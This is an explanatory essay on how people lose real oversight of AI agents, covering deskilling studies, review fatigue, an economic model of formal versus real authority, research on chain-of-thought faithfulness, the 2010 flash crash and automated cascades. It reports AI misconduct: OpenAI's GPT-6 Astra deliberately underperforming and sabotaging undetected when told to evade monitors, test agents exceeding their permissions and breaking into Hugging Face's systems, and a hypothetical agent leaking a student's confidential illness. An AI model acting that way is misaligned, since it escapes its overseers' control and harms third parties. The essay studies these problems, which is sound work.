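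People lose track of what a system is doing faster than they lose the skill to do the work themselves. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for this loss of awareness, in which an operator who has been passively watching no longer knows the system's current state well enough to take over. A programmer who gives an agent a task at nine and checks the result at noon may be able to write such code herself, yet need an hour to find out what the agent changed and why. She can catch up if there is time, but reading the log won't restore the ability of someone who has lost the skill, or supply it to someone who never had it.

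Airlines have dealt with both problems for decades. The Straits Times column notes that airlines train pilots in how the automation works and can fail, and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines after they have used AI. That study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025, looked at AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. A higher rate means fewer patients later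 develop colorectal cancer or die of it.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced the AI system into routine practice but still performed some examinations without it. They compared the unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 examinations. They found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) before the introduction and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

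But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. According to the review, the drop could come from a trend over time, the season or a change in the mix of patients. For example, if doctors began to use the AI system for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have fewer adenomas, and the detection rate among them would fall even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop continues, levels off or reverses.

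By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that beginners who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. That study was also retrospective and covered only six doctors. AI that points out growths may teach trainees what to look for but make experts look less carefully. This is a plausible way to reconcile the two results, but there is too little evidence to confirm it. A more recent Norwegian paper, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, also calls the evidence on both improvement and deskilling scarce.

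### Learning to code with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less from a task if AI helps them do it. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand the concepts behind it, all of which Shen and Tamkin consider important for overseeing AI-written code. They left out questions on writing code so that syntax errors, which AI or a web search can easily correct, would affect the scores less.

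In Anthropic's summary of the trial, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how. The AI group was not significantly faster, although some people without AI did not finish.

Keeping the control group from using AI was difficult. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings for AI use.

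The recordings also showed that people in the AI group worked in very different ways:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
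| Began with questions, then handed over all the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who tried to understand the code scored about as well as, or better than, those who had no AI. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work. The two who scored 86 per cent might have done well under any conditions, so the table cannot prove that asking questions protects learning.

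In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they simply hand a problem to a model, but he objects to drawing broad conclusions from the study. The assistant was GPT-4o, which was already an old model. About half the AI group spent most of their time retyping its code by hand, and the rest were about 25 per cent faster than the people without AI. He also argues that someone who learns less from each task may learn as much overall by doing more tasks. If a programmer learns 75 per cent as much per task, she needs to finish a third more tasks to learn the same amount, and a 25 per cent gain in speed would bring her close to that.

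This is a fair point about total learning, but it may not help an overseer. Goedecke expects the faster programmer to learn about more things in less depth, and finding a fault in unfamiliar code takes depth. The trial's participants also used a chat assistant and had to explain to it what they wanted. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which need less explanation.

Unlike the Polish study, which concerns the loss of an existing skill, this trial concerns people who never acquire the skill. An organisation could have this problem without noticing, because nobody's performance gets worse. Its experienced staff can still check the AI's work, but no one is learning to replace them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Controlled trials can measure learning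 but are small, and the data from millions of users only show how people use AI, not what they learn.

Review work may also be a poor way to acquire the missing skill, because reviewers who never find out which of their approvals were mistakes have little chance to improve. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students, commenting on at least five conversations a week each. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. A redesigned interface let them choose which conversations to read and share them with other tutors. This made the work more interesting, but they remained unsure whether it had any effect. The lecturer had deliberately held back most of the changes they suggested, so this job gave unusually little feedback.

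### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseeing an AI agent wears down the attention, judgement and expertise the job needs, and that current agents make this worse because their designers prioritise speed and completed tasks. Their evidence includes studies of lost skill, reports from developers who find review stultifying, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI.

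Much of this evidence is about using AI rather than overseeing it. Shen and Tamkin's worst performers let the assistant do the work instead of supervising it closely, while those who questioned its code did well. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that people lose skill, or fail to gain it, when they hand over the thinking. Routine approval is an easy way to do that, but more demanding oversight might have the opposite effect.

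Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would make oversight more demanding in this way. A reviewer could record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it does not anchor her judgement. At an important step, the software could prompt her to state the assumption her approval depends on. Other remedies would require less of her attention. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, and automated checks could handle anything that needs no judgement.

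Employers would have to do the rest. They could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and regularly have them do the underlying work without AI. They could also keep review separate from any job that benefits when the AI's output is approved, and drop targets that reward volume, such as doubling merged pull requests at the software company He and colleagues studied. To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, employers could plant known errors, as Anthropic's vendor did, or watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows her employer times her can leave each prompt open while she answers email.

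Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The February data on Claude Code show that users adapt, but not whether they catch more errors as a result.

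Better explanations and logs would solve only part of the problem. An explanation can be wrong, and a fluent one may increase trust without improving judgement. A better display also can't help someone who is exhausted or lacks the expertise to understand it.

Mitchell and colleagues last address the objection that people will not need to watch AI systems once training has made them reliably do what people want. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that much of the training depends on human approval, which could create a feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts her approval as a success. Training then favours confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which are even easier to approve. They present this loop as a risk and have not observed all of it in a real product. It also depends on developers treating approvals as evidence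 of quality, which they could avoid by independently checking a sample.

Anthropic's August experiment suggests that breaks and rotations would not be enough. Even if they kept a reviewer as alert as a tester at the start of a session, she would stop only about 1.7 of the 10 dangerous commands in the earlier example, up from 0.5. Giving reviewers fewer and more important decisions, with the time and knowledge to judge them, may help more, but the experiment did not test that.

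## Formal authority without causal understanding

Time and attention help a reviewer only if she knows enough to judge what she is approving. Without that knowledge, she can still approve or reject a proposal, and her organisation may treat her answer as final, but the person or system that made the proposal has in effect already decided.

Economists studied this situation among people long before there were AI agents. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why people with formal authority often lack real authority, defined as effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board of directors. The board may be strongly influenced by the top executives, who often approve their divisions' projects without examining them. People with the right to overrule a proposal don't use it when the person below them knows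 much more and wants roughly the same thing. Approving without checking can therefore be sensible, because a boss who knows nothing about the options might well pick a worse one.

The German sociologist Max Weber made a similar point about governments early in the twentieth century. In a chapter on bureaucracy reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he compared the political master of trained officials to "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a king, an elected president, a parliament or the people themselves. Even Frederick the Great, an absolute monarch, could not abolish serfdom in Prussia by decree, because his officials treated his angry orders as the passing ideas of an amateur and ignored them.

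### How good results can hide a loss of control

Aghion and Tirole turn this into a simple model. Economists call the person with formal authority the principal and the person who works for her the agent. This section calls them the "boss" and the "subordinate" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

The two of them are looking for a project. With probability E, the boss finds out which project is best for her, chooses it and gets the benefit B. If she does not find out, there is still a probability e that the subordinate knows the options. He then proposes his own favourite and she approves it. His favourite brings her αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their aims agree. If neither of them knows anything, they do nothing and she gets nothing. Leaving out the cost of her effort, her expected benefit is:

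EB + (1 − E)eαB

The subordinate settles the matter in a share (1 − E)e of all cases. Suppose that B is 1 and that he is well informed, with e = 0.95. The table shows what happens if the boss used to be informed half the time and is now informed only one time in twenty:

| | E = 0.5 | E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases the subordinate settles | 48% | 90% |
| Boss's benefit if their aims mostly agree (α = 0.9) | 0.93 | 0.86 |
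| Boss's benefit if their aims agree much less (α = 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.50 |

When their aims mostly agree, the boss loses only about 7 per cent of her benefit. Anyone judging the arrangement by its results would see little to worry about, even though the subordinate now decides nine cases out of ten. When their aims agree less, the same change reduces her benefit by almost a third.

She is worst off if their aims diverge after she has stopped checking. If α falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while she is still informed half the time, her benefit drops by 0.19. If she is informed only one time in twenty, it drops by 0.36, and she is less likely to find out why.

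With an AI agent, α can fall without anyone intending it. The developer may update the model behind the group head's mail agent, or her group may start a confidential project that the agent's instructions do not mention. Baum and colleagues caution that the economists' theory assumes a subordinate with his own interests, which they think does not carry over to AI systems. They would replace diverging interests with misalignment and drift, in which the system has picked up tendencies that differ from what its user specified, but the arithmetic is the same for either cause.

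The full model includes effort, which makes a busy boss's position look better. A subordinate who expects less interference has more reason to learn about the options, because he is more likely to get his way. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm always does best to overload its managers to some degree, since this encourages their subordinates to take initiative. An AI agent probably does not work harder when nobody is checking, so its user gains only the time she saves.

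The model also assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing. Without that assumption, a good record can be very misleading. Suppose his proposals bring her a benefit of 1 nine times out of ten and a loss the tenth time. If the loss is greater than 9, she does better to refuse everything she has not checked. If only one proposal in a thousand is bad, the loss has to exceed 999 for refusal to be better, but she may approve proposals for months before she sees a bad one. A leaked result could easily harm the group head more than many well-handled letters help her. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole accept that an uninformed boss who faces possible losses can still use her formal authority by withholding approval until the subordinate gives her enough information to rule out the harmful project.

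Watching and stepping in later protects an overseer less than it seems to. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who lets a subordinate start a project and can stop him afterwards at some cost. She overrules him only when leaving the project alone would cost her more than reversing it, so she leaves smaller losses uncorrected even when she notices them.

### The objective, the result and the causal chain

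An approver often needs to know how a system's objective led to its result, as well as what the objective and result were.

Suppose the group head tells her agent to ask a funder for two more weeks to finish a report. The objective is legitimate, and the funder's reply confirms that she got the extension. But the agent persuaded the funder by mentioning that one of the group head's doctoral students was in hospital, which it had learned from a message the student sent her in confidence. She would never have approved the request, even though everything in it was true.

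The interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed most fully, explains what she lacks. On this account, one thing causes another if the second would change when the first is changed by a means that does not affect the second in any other way. Someone who understands a causal chain can therefore work out what would have happened if one of its steps had been different.

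The group head would want to know whether the funder would have agreed without hearing about the student. If so, she can forbid such disclosures and lose nothing. If not, the ban will lose her some extensions in future, which she may gladly accept. She would also want to know whether the agent would have withheld the information if the student had marked the message "confidential". If so, asking her students to mark such messages could prevent a repeat. If not, she needs a stronger measure, such as keeping those messages away from the agent.

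A log of the agent's actions would show the disclosure, and that alone would justify an objection. But she could not tell from the log which of the hundred things the agent had read led it to mention the student, or what it would do next time.

She does not need to understand the chain for every task. If the agent alphabetizes a list of references, she can check the result completely, and the sorting affects nobody. She needs to understand the chain when the steps themselves can do harm, when she cannot fully check the result, or when she is about to let the same process run again on other cases.

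Some approval arrangements make causal understanding very hard to get. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, call it "trivial monitoring" when a person can stop a machine or let it continue but cannot otherwise influence its output. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject works like this, and the driver may have no idea how it chose that route. If the planner asks her questions as it plans, such as whether she prefers speed or low fuel use, she also learns something from each question about what it is doing at that point. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million possible routes, too many for anyone to compare in a list at the end.

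### Does a model's stated reasoning explain its answer?

Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text reliably described what led to the answer, an approver could learn the causes by reading it. Researchers have checked its reliability with interventionist tests, in which they change something and observe whether the answer changes.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful is to put a hint in a question and see whether the model mentions using it. According to Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* found that models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more encouraging earlier study, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without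 reasoning training, but that study covered only one kind of hint, on multiple-choice questions.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used hints to test whether a model's written reasoning affected its answers. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 descriptions of people's conduct and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Most people thought the writer was, and the hint suggested the opposite. The model gave the hinted answer 37 per cent of the time without the hint and 95 per cent of the time with it. The researchers also restarted the model many times from each step of its reasoning to measure how likely it was to reach the same answer. At least one step clearly changed this likelihood in 58 per cent of responses without the hint, but in only 15 per cent with it. In most cases, the hint had apparently settled the answer before the model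 began its reasoning.

A model's written reasoning seems to matter more to its answer when the task is hard for it. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. On school mathematics problems, only 3.9 per cent of these continuations ended in a wrong answer, because the model usually ignored the altered step or corrected it. The figure was 22.3 per cent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of alteration differed between these sets, but the gap was even larger in a comparison that changed only numbers, where errors carried through to the answer 16 times as often on difficult arithmetic as on school problems.

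Jia and Mu argue that monitoring a model's written reasoning is difficult on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks the reasoning reveals little about how the model got its answer, and on hard tasks errors spread before a monitor can intervene. The first concern is well supported, but the second seems too pessimistic because it assumes that the system acts before anyone has read the reasoning. If the system has to wait, reasoning that affects the answer is exactly what a monitor would want to read. Their experiments used three fairly small open models, and the gap between easy and hard tasks was narrower in the one trained specifically for reasoning. They also tested only whether the written reasoning affects the answer, which it can do while omitting other influences.

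Even when some of the text matters, a reader has to work out which part. Du and colleagues describe two steps in a model's solution to a geometry problem, both of which raised the possibility of an error. One did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The other led the model to find a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52 per cent to 94 per cent. In one set of tests, only about 1.8 per cent of steps clearly mattered.

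Du and colleagues also tried to train AI models to find these steps from the text alone. In solutions with a wrong answer, 55 to 60 per cent of the better models' most confident choices were right. In solutions with a correct answer, only 8 to 16 per cent were, although measurement noise would have allowed about 72 per cent. Wrong solutions may have been easier because the decisive step was often the one that stated the final answer. Accuracy on correct solutions would still help an approver more, because most of what she sees will look correct.

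People may struggle to tell which steps in a model's written reasoning affected later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 graduates the reasoning that two models had written for simple mathematics problems. For each of 50 sentences, participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would have changed what the model wrote there if it had been deleted. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Experience with AI did not help. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same answer, it was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

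One of the questions shows why this was so hard. The model had written "Each sprint is 60 meters". Deleting the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made a difference, but deleting one that gave the length of each sprint did not, although that would be the natural guess. The model could still find the length in the original problem. The test therefore measures whether people can trace how one sentence led to another, which is a demanding standard. Someone who fails it might still notice a plan to disclose a student's illness, if the model wrote the plan down.

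An overseer can also test a stated reason without trusting it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with their own statements, describes changing the factor the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. If the mail agent says it declined a meeting because it clashed with a lecture, the group head can remove the lecture from a copy of her calendar and give the agent the same invitation again. If it still declines, the lecture was probably not the real reason. This takes extra time, so she could do it only for a sample of the agent's decisions.

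### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

The evidence so far comes mainly from models that are small or no longer current. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models, on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage, without being detected. Gizmodo quoted OpenAI's more detailed safety document as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

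These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid its monitors, so they show what Astra can do when told to rather than what it does in ordinary work. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. This evidence is weaker to the extent that the flags depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning rather than what it did, because fewer flags could also mean that the reasoning had become less revealing.

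OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of checking models beyond reading their chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that lets a model pass information through the same layers several times before producing any text. Some outside experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable.

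### Did ministers and chief executives ever understand?

Formal authority without causal understanding is perhaps not new. Ministers approve budgets for hospitals they could not run, and chief executives approve software they could not write. Aghion and Tirole observe that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive's decisions. If people accept this from governments and companies, it may seem unreasonable to demand more from someone who oversees an AI agent.

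It would be unreasonable to demand that a minister or executive understand every step her subordinates take, but she has several ways of finding out whether their aims or methods have departed from her own. In the model, a boss can accept a low E if she is likely to notice when α falls. How well the comparison holds depends on whether an overseer of AI has equally good ways of noticing.

A minister can summon the official who wrote a recommendation and ask why he rejected the alternative, then compare his answer with the files and with what his colleagues say. This has never worked perfectly. Weber described how officials keep their knowledge secret and resist parliaments that seek expert information of their own. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate benefits from withholding what he knows if his aims differ enough from his boss's. People also misreport their own reasons without meaning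 to. An AI agent will answer questions too, but its answer may be a plausible account that had little to do with its decision. But an overseer can rerun the agent with one fact changed to see whether its decision changes, which a minister cannot do with an official. Questioning may therefore become more powerful with AI, provided that people test the answers.

Shared training is harder to replace. A manager and her staff have usually learned similar professional habits, so she can guess how they will handle a case that her instructions do not cover. If one of them misunderstands a priority, she can explain why it matters and check whether he understands. Baum and colleagues argue that AI agents lack this professional training, and that a conversation may not change how they tend to act. The agent's instructions therefore have to state what a human secretary would take for granted. This may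 be somewhat overstated, since language models learn from a great deal of human writing and often follow unstated conventions. An agent may well know that a student's illness is private, but the group head has less reason to assume it will act on that knowledge than she would with an experienced secretary.

Sanctions work on people partly because people anticipate them. Weber noted that a monarch could easily replace awkward officials because others were always waiting for promotion, and an official who knows this has a reason to behave well before anyone catches him. Nobody can rely on the threat of replacement to make an AI agent behave well. Its developer can retrain it and its user can restrict its access, but only after they discover the fault. Replacing it with another copy of the same model also leaves the same weaknesses in place, whereas a new official would have different ones.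 Courts and regulators can still penalise the company behind the system, which gives its staff a reason to look for faults.

Rulers who could not judge an expert's advice have often asked another expert. Weber described councils in which a king kept "one expert in check by others" and so got a fuller picture than any one of them would have given him. He also thought that a constitutional king often had more influence over his administration than an absolute one, because he learned from public criticism what his officials would not tell him. An overseer of AI can get a second opinion from another model in seconds, but it will be less useful than a rival adviser's if both models learned from similar data and make similar mistakes. Opposition parties and newspapers also don't usually examine the work of a private company's agent.

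All these channels take time, so speed weakens them. According to Weber, councils of experts lost influence once governments needed quick and unambiguous decisions. Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result for a boss deciding how long to investigate a proposal while its value runs out. The less time there is, the sooner she gives up and approves it, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she does not investigate at all. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they become involved only when it arrives.

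A minister's officials may work on a new rule for months, which gives colleagues, lawyers and lobbyists time to object. The mail agent writes to the funder a few seconds after reading the student's message. The group head could gain some time too by making the agent hold any message that draws on someone else's private correspondence. She could then ask why it had mentioned the student, and try the request without that sentence.

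## Chains of automated decisions and the response times of regulators

If the group head's agent holds a message for her, she has time to question that decision. Once the message has gone out and another organisation's system has acted on it, stopping her agent may no longer help. This can start a cascade, a chain in which one automated decision triggers others, often in systems with different owners.

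Suppose an academic's lecture moves to another week, but nobody updates her calendar. Her AI agent sees a clash and turns down an invitation to speak at a conference. The organisers' agent offers her place to someone else. Her university's booking system cancels her flight because she is no longer on the programme, and the funder's system then withdraws her travel grant. If each system acts five seconds after the one before it, the grant is gone 15 seconds after her agent declined. Every system followed its instructions, so an overseer who checked any one of them would have found no fault in it.

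### Perrow's two conditions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that events in different parts of a system can combine in ways that nobody planned and that people cannot easily see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack in which to stop or recover.

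Complex interactions between systems are hard to test fully because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of systems. Ten systems that can all affect one another form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950, not counting chains of three or more. An organisation can test each of its own systems thoroughly and still miss most of these combinations, especially those that involve someone else's system.

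Either feature is easier to manage without the other. If the booking system waited until the next morning before cancelling flights, the group head could read the notice and correct the mistake, even if a strange chain of events had led to it. A fast chain with simple interactions is also manageable, as anti-lock brakes show.

Organisations usually assign an overseer to one system and give her that system's log and stop button. When the systems interact in complex ways, no single log shows the fault. When they are also tightly coupled, the overseers have no time to call one another and combine their logs, so nobody oversees the systems as a whole. This can happen whether or not Perrow was right to make the much stronger claim that such accidents are unavoidable.

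### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented cascade occurred in American financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), reconstructs what happened, in places to the second.

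At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts on an earlier occasion, when it combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account.

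The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly but rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those three minutes, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many of them with one another. The mutual fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

The 9 per cent rule created a feedback loop. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though there are no new buyers who want to keep them. The rule treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, which might have been reasonable on an ordinary day.

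Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 futures contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds. Meanwhile, firms that profit from price differences between markets were buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

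At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, without anyone having diagnosed the problem or decided to intervene.

The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. The size of the order therefore cannot by itself explain the crash, which also depended heavily on how other programs were reacting to the order.

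A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop after a large price move, so that staff could check whether the data were correct and how much risk the firm was taking. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the stops removed many of the buyers. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could cover only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

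Sell orders in some shares then met only "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that firms post when they do not want to trade but must still quote a price to buy and a price to sell. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, as staff finished their checks and their firms returned to the market. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40.

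Automatic pauses seem to have helped in the E-Mini market and done harm in the stock market. A likely reason is that the exchange stopped all E-Mini trading at once, whereas each firm trading shares could pause only its own trading, so firms withdrew one by one while orders kept arriving.

### Five months to explain half an hour

The crash and recovery took 28 minutes, from the mutual fund's first sale until most prices had returned to normal. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full findings to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. That delay was more than 7,000 times as long as the event. An advisory committee's recommendations followed in February 2011. The SEC had already announced new circuit breakers for individual shares soon after the preliminary findings.

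The full findings did not settle what caused the crash. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants denied that the mutual fund's sale had caused it. Eric Hunsader, chief executive of the market data distributor Nanex, called the fund's program a red herring. By the official figures, longer-term sellers as a group made net sales of more than 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, and the fund's program accounted for less than half of them. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement on the findings, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit". He said the markets were already nervous and short of buyers when the large sale sent them into shock.

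In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-Mini market. They alleged that he had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but his plea does not show how much of the fall he caused.

The "time to understand" in the timing condition was minutes for someone watching one agent delete files, but months for investigators studying a cascade across two markets, even though they had detailed trading records and the power to demand answers. The exchange could stop the fall only because its rule did not require anyone to understand the fall first.

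### Price moves shorter than a human reaction

The flash crash lasted long enough for people to watch it. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, including Hunsader, looked for price moves that ended before anyone could react. They published their results in 2013, after an early version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012). According to *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013), they defined a crash as a fall of at least 0.8 per cent within a second and a half, in which the share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up. They also counted upward spikes.

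Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices in data from 2006 to 2011, or at least a dozen per trading day, spread over many shares. They argued that trading had changed abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone at timescales below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. No person can respond in that time. They concluded that, because financial markets have no controller who can step in as events unfold, protection depends on choosing the trading rules well.

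It is less clear how much these events matter. A fall of 0.8 per cent that ends within a second may cost a few traders money and affect nobody else. Johnson and colleagues observed that market volatility seemed to rise with the cumulative number of events, and *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* suggests that small fractures might build up into a large crash. But a cumulative count can only go up, so it will appear to rise with anything else that grew over those years, and the period includes the 2008 financial crisis. The evidence that machines trade too fast for people to intervene is much stronger than the evidence that small crashes lead to large ones.

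AI agents could make market cascades harder to predict, because an agent can change its approach as it goes instead of following a formula like the 9 per cent rule. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole, was concerned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that firms using similar models might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely, without anyone intending this.

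The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring for such problems and lacked comparable data. The Bank's committee was describing what might happen, not crashes that AI agents had already caused. But a regulator that did not know which firms used similar models could not tell whether the danger was growing.

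### How long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents

After a market crash, investigators can consult the exchange's records to find out who sold what, but no comparable shared record exists for most of what AI agents do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For more than a week, neither company knew whose agents they were.

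Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gives the earliest dates. Most of the later ones come from Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents going beyond their permissions |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
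| 8 July | The main part of the intrusion begins |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion peaks and ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly, without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Another monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that the agents were its own |
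| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Some of these dates are approximate. An earlier article, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), put the start at 9 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no exact day for the containment. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

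OpenAI recognised its agents 12 days after the main intrusion began and a week after it ended. The victim's two days are not directly comparable, because they are counted from detection rather than from the start of the intrusion, and a company under attack has an obvious reason to investigate. Still, OpenAI could have switched the agents off, and it was among the last to know that it needed to. It has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

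A faster regulator would have had trouble helping. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, but until 20 July nobody could have told an official which company to order to stop.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

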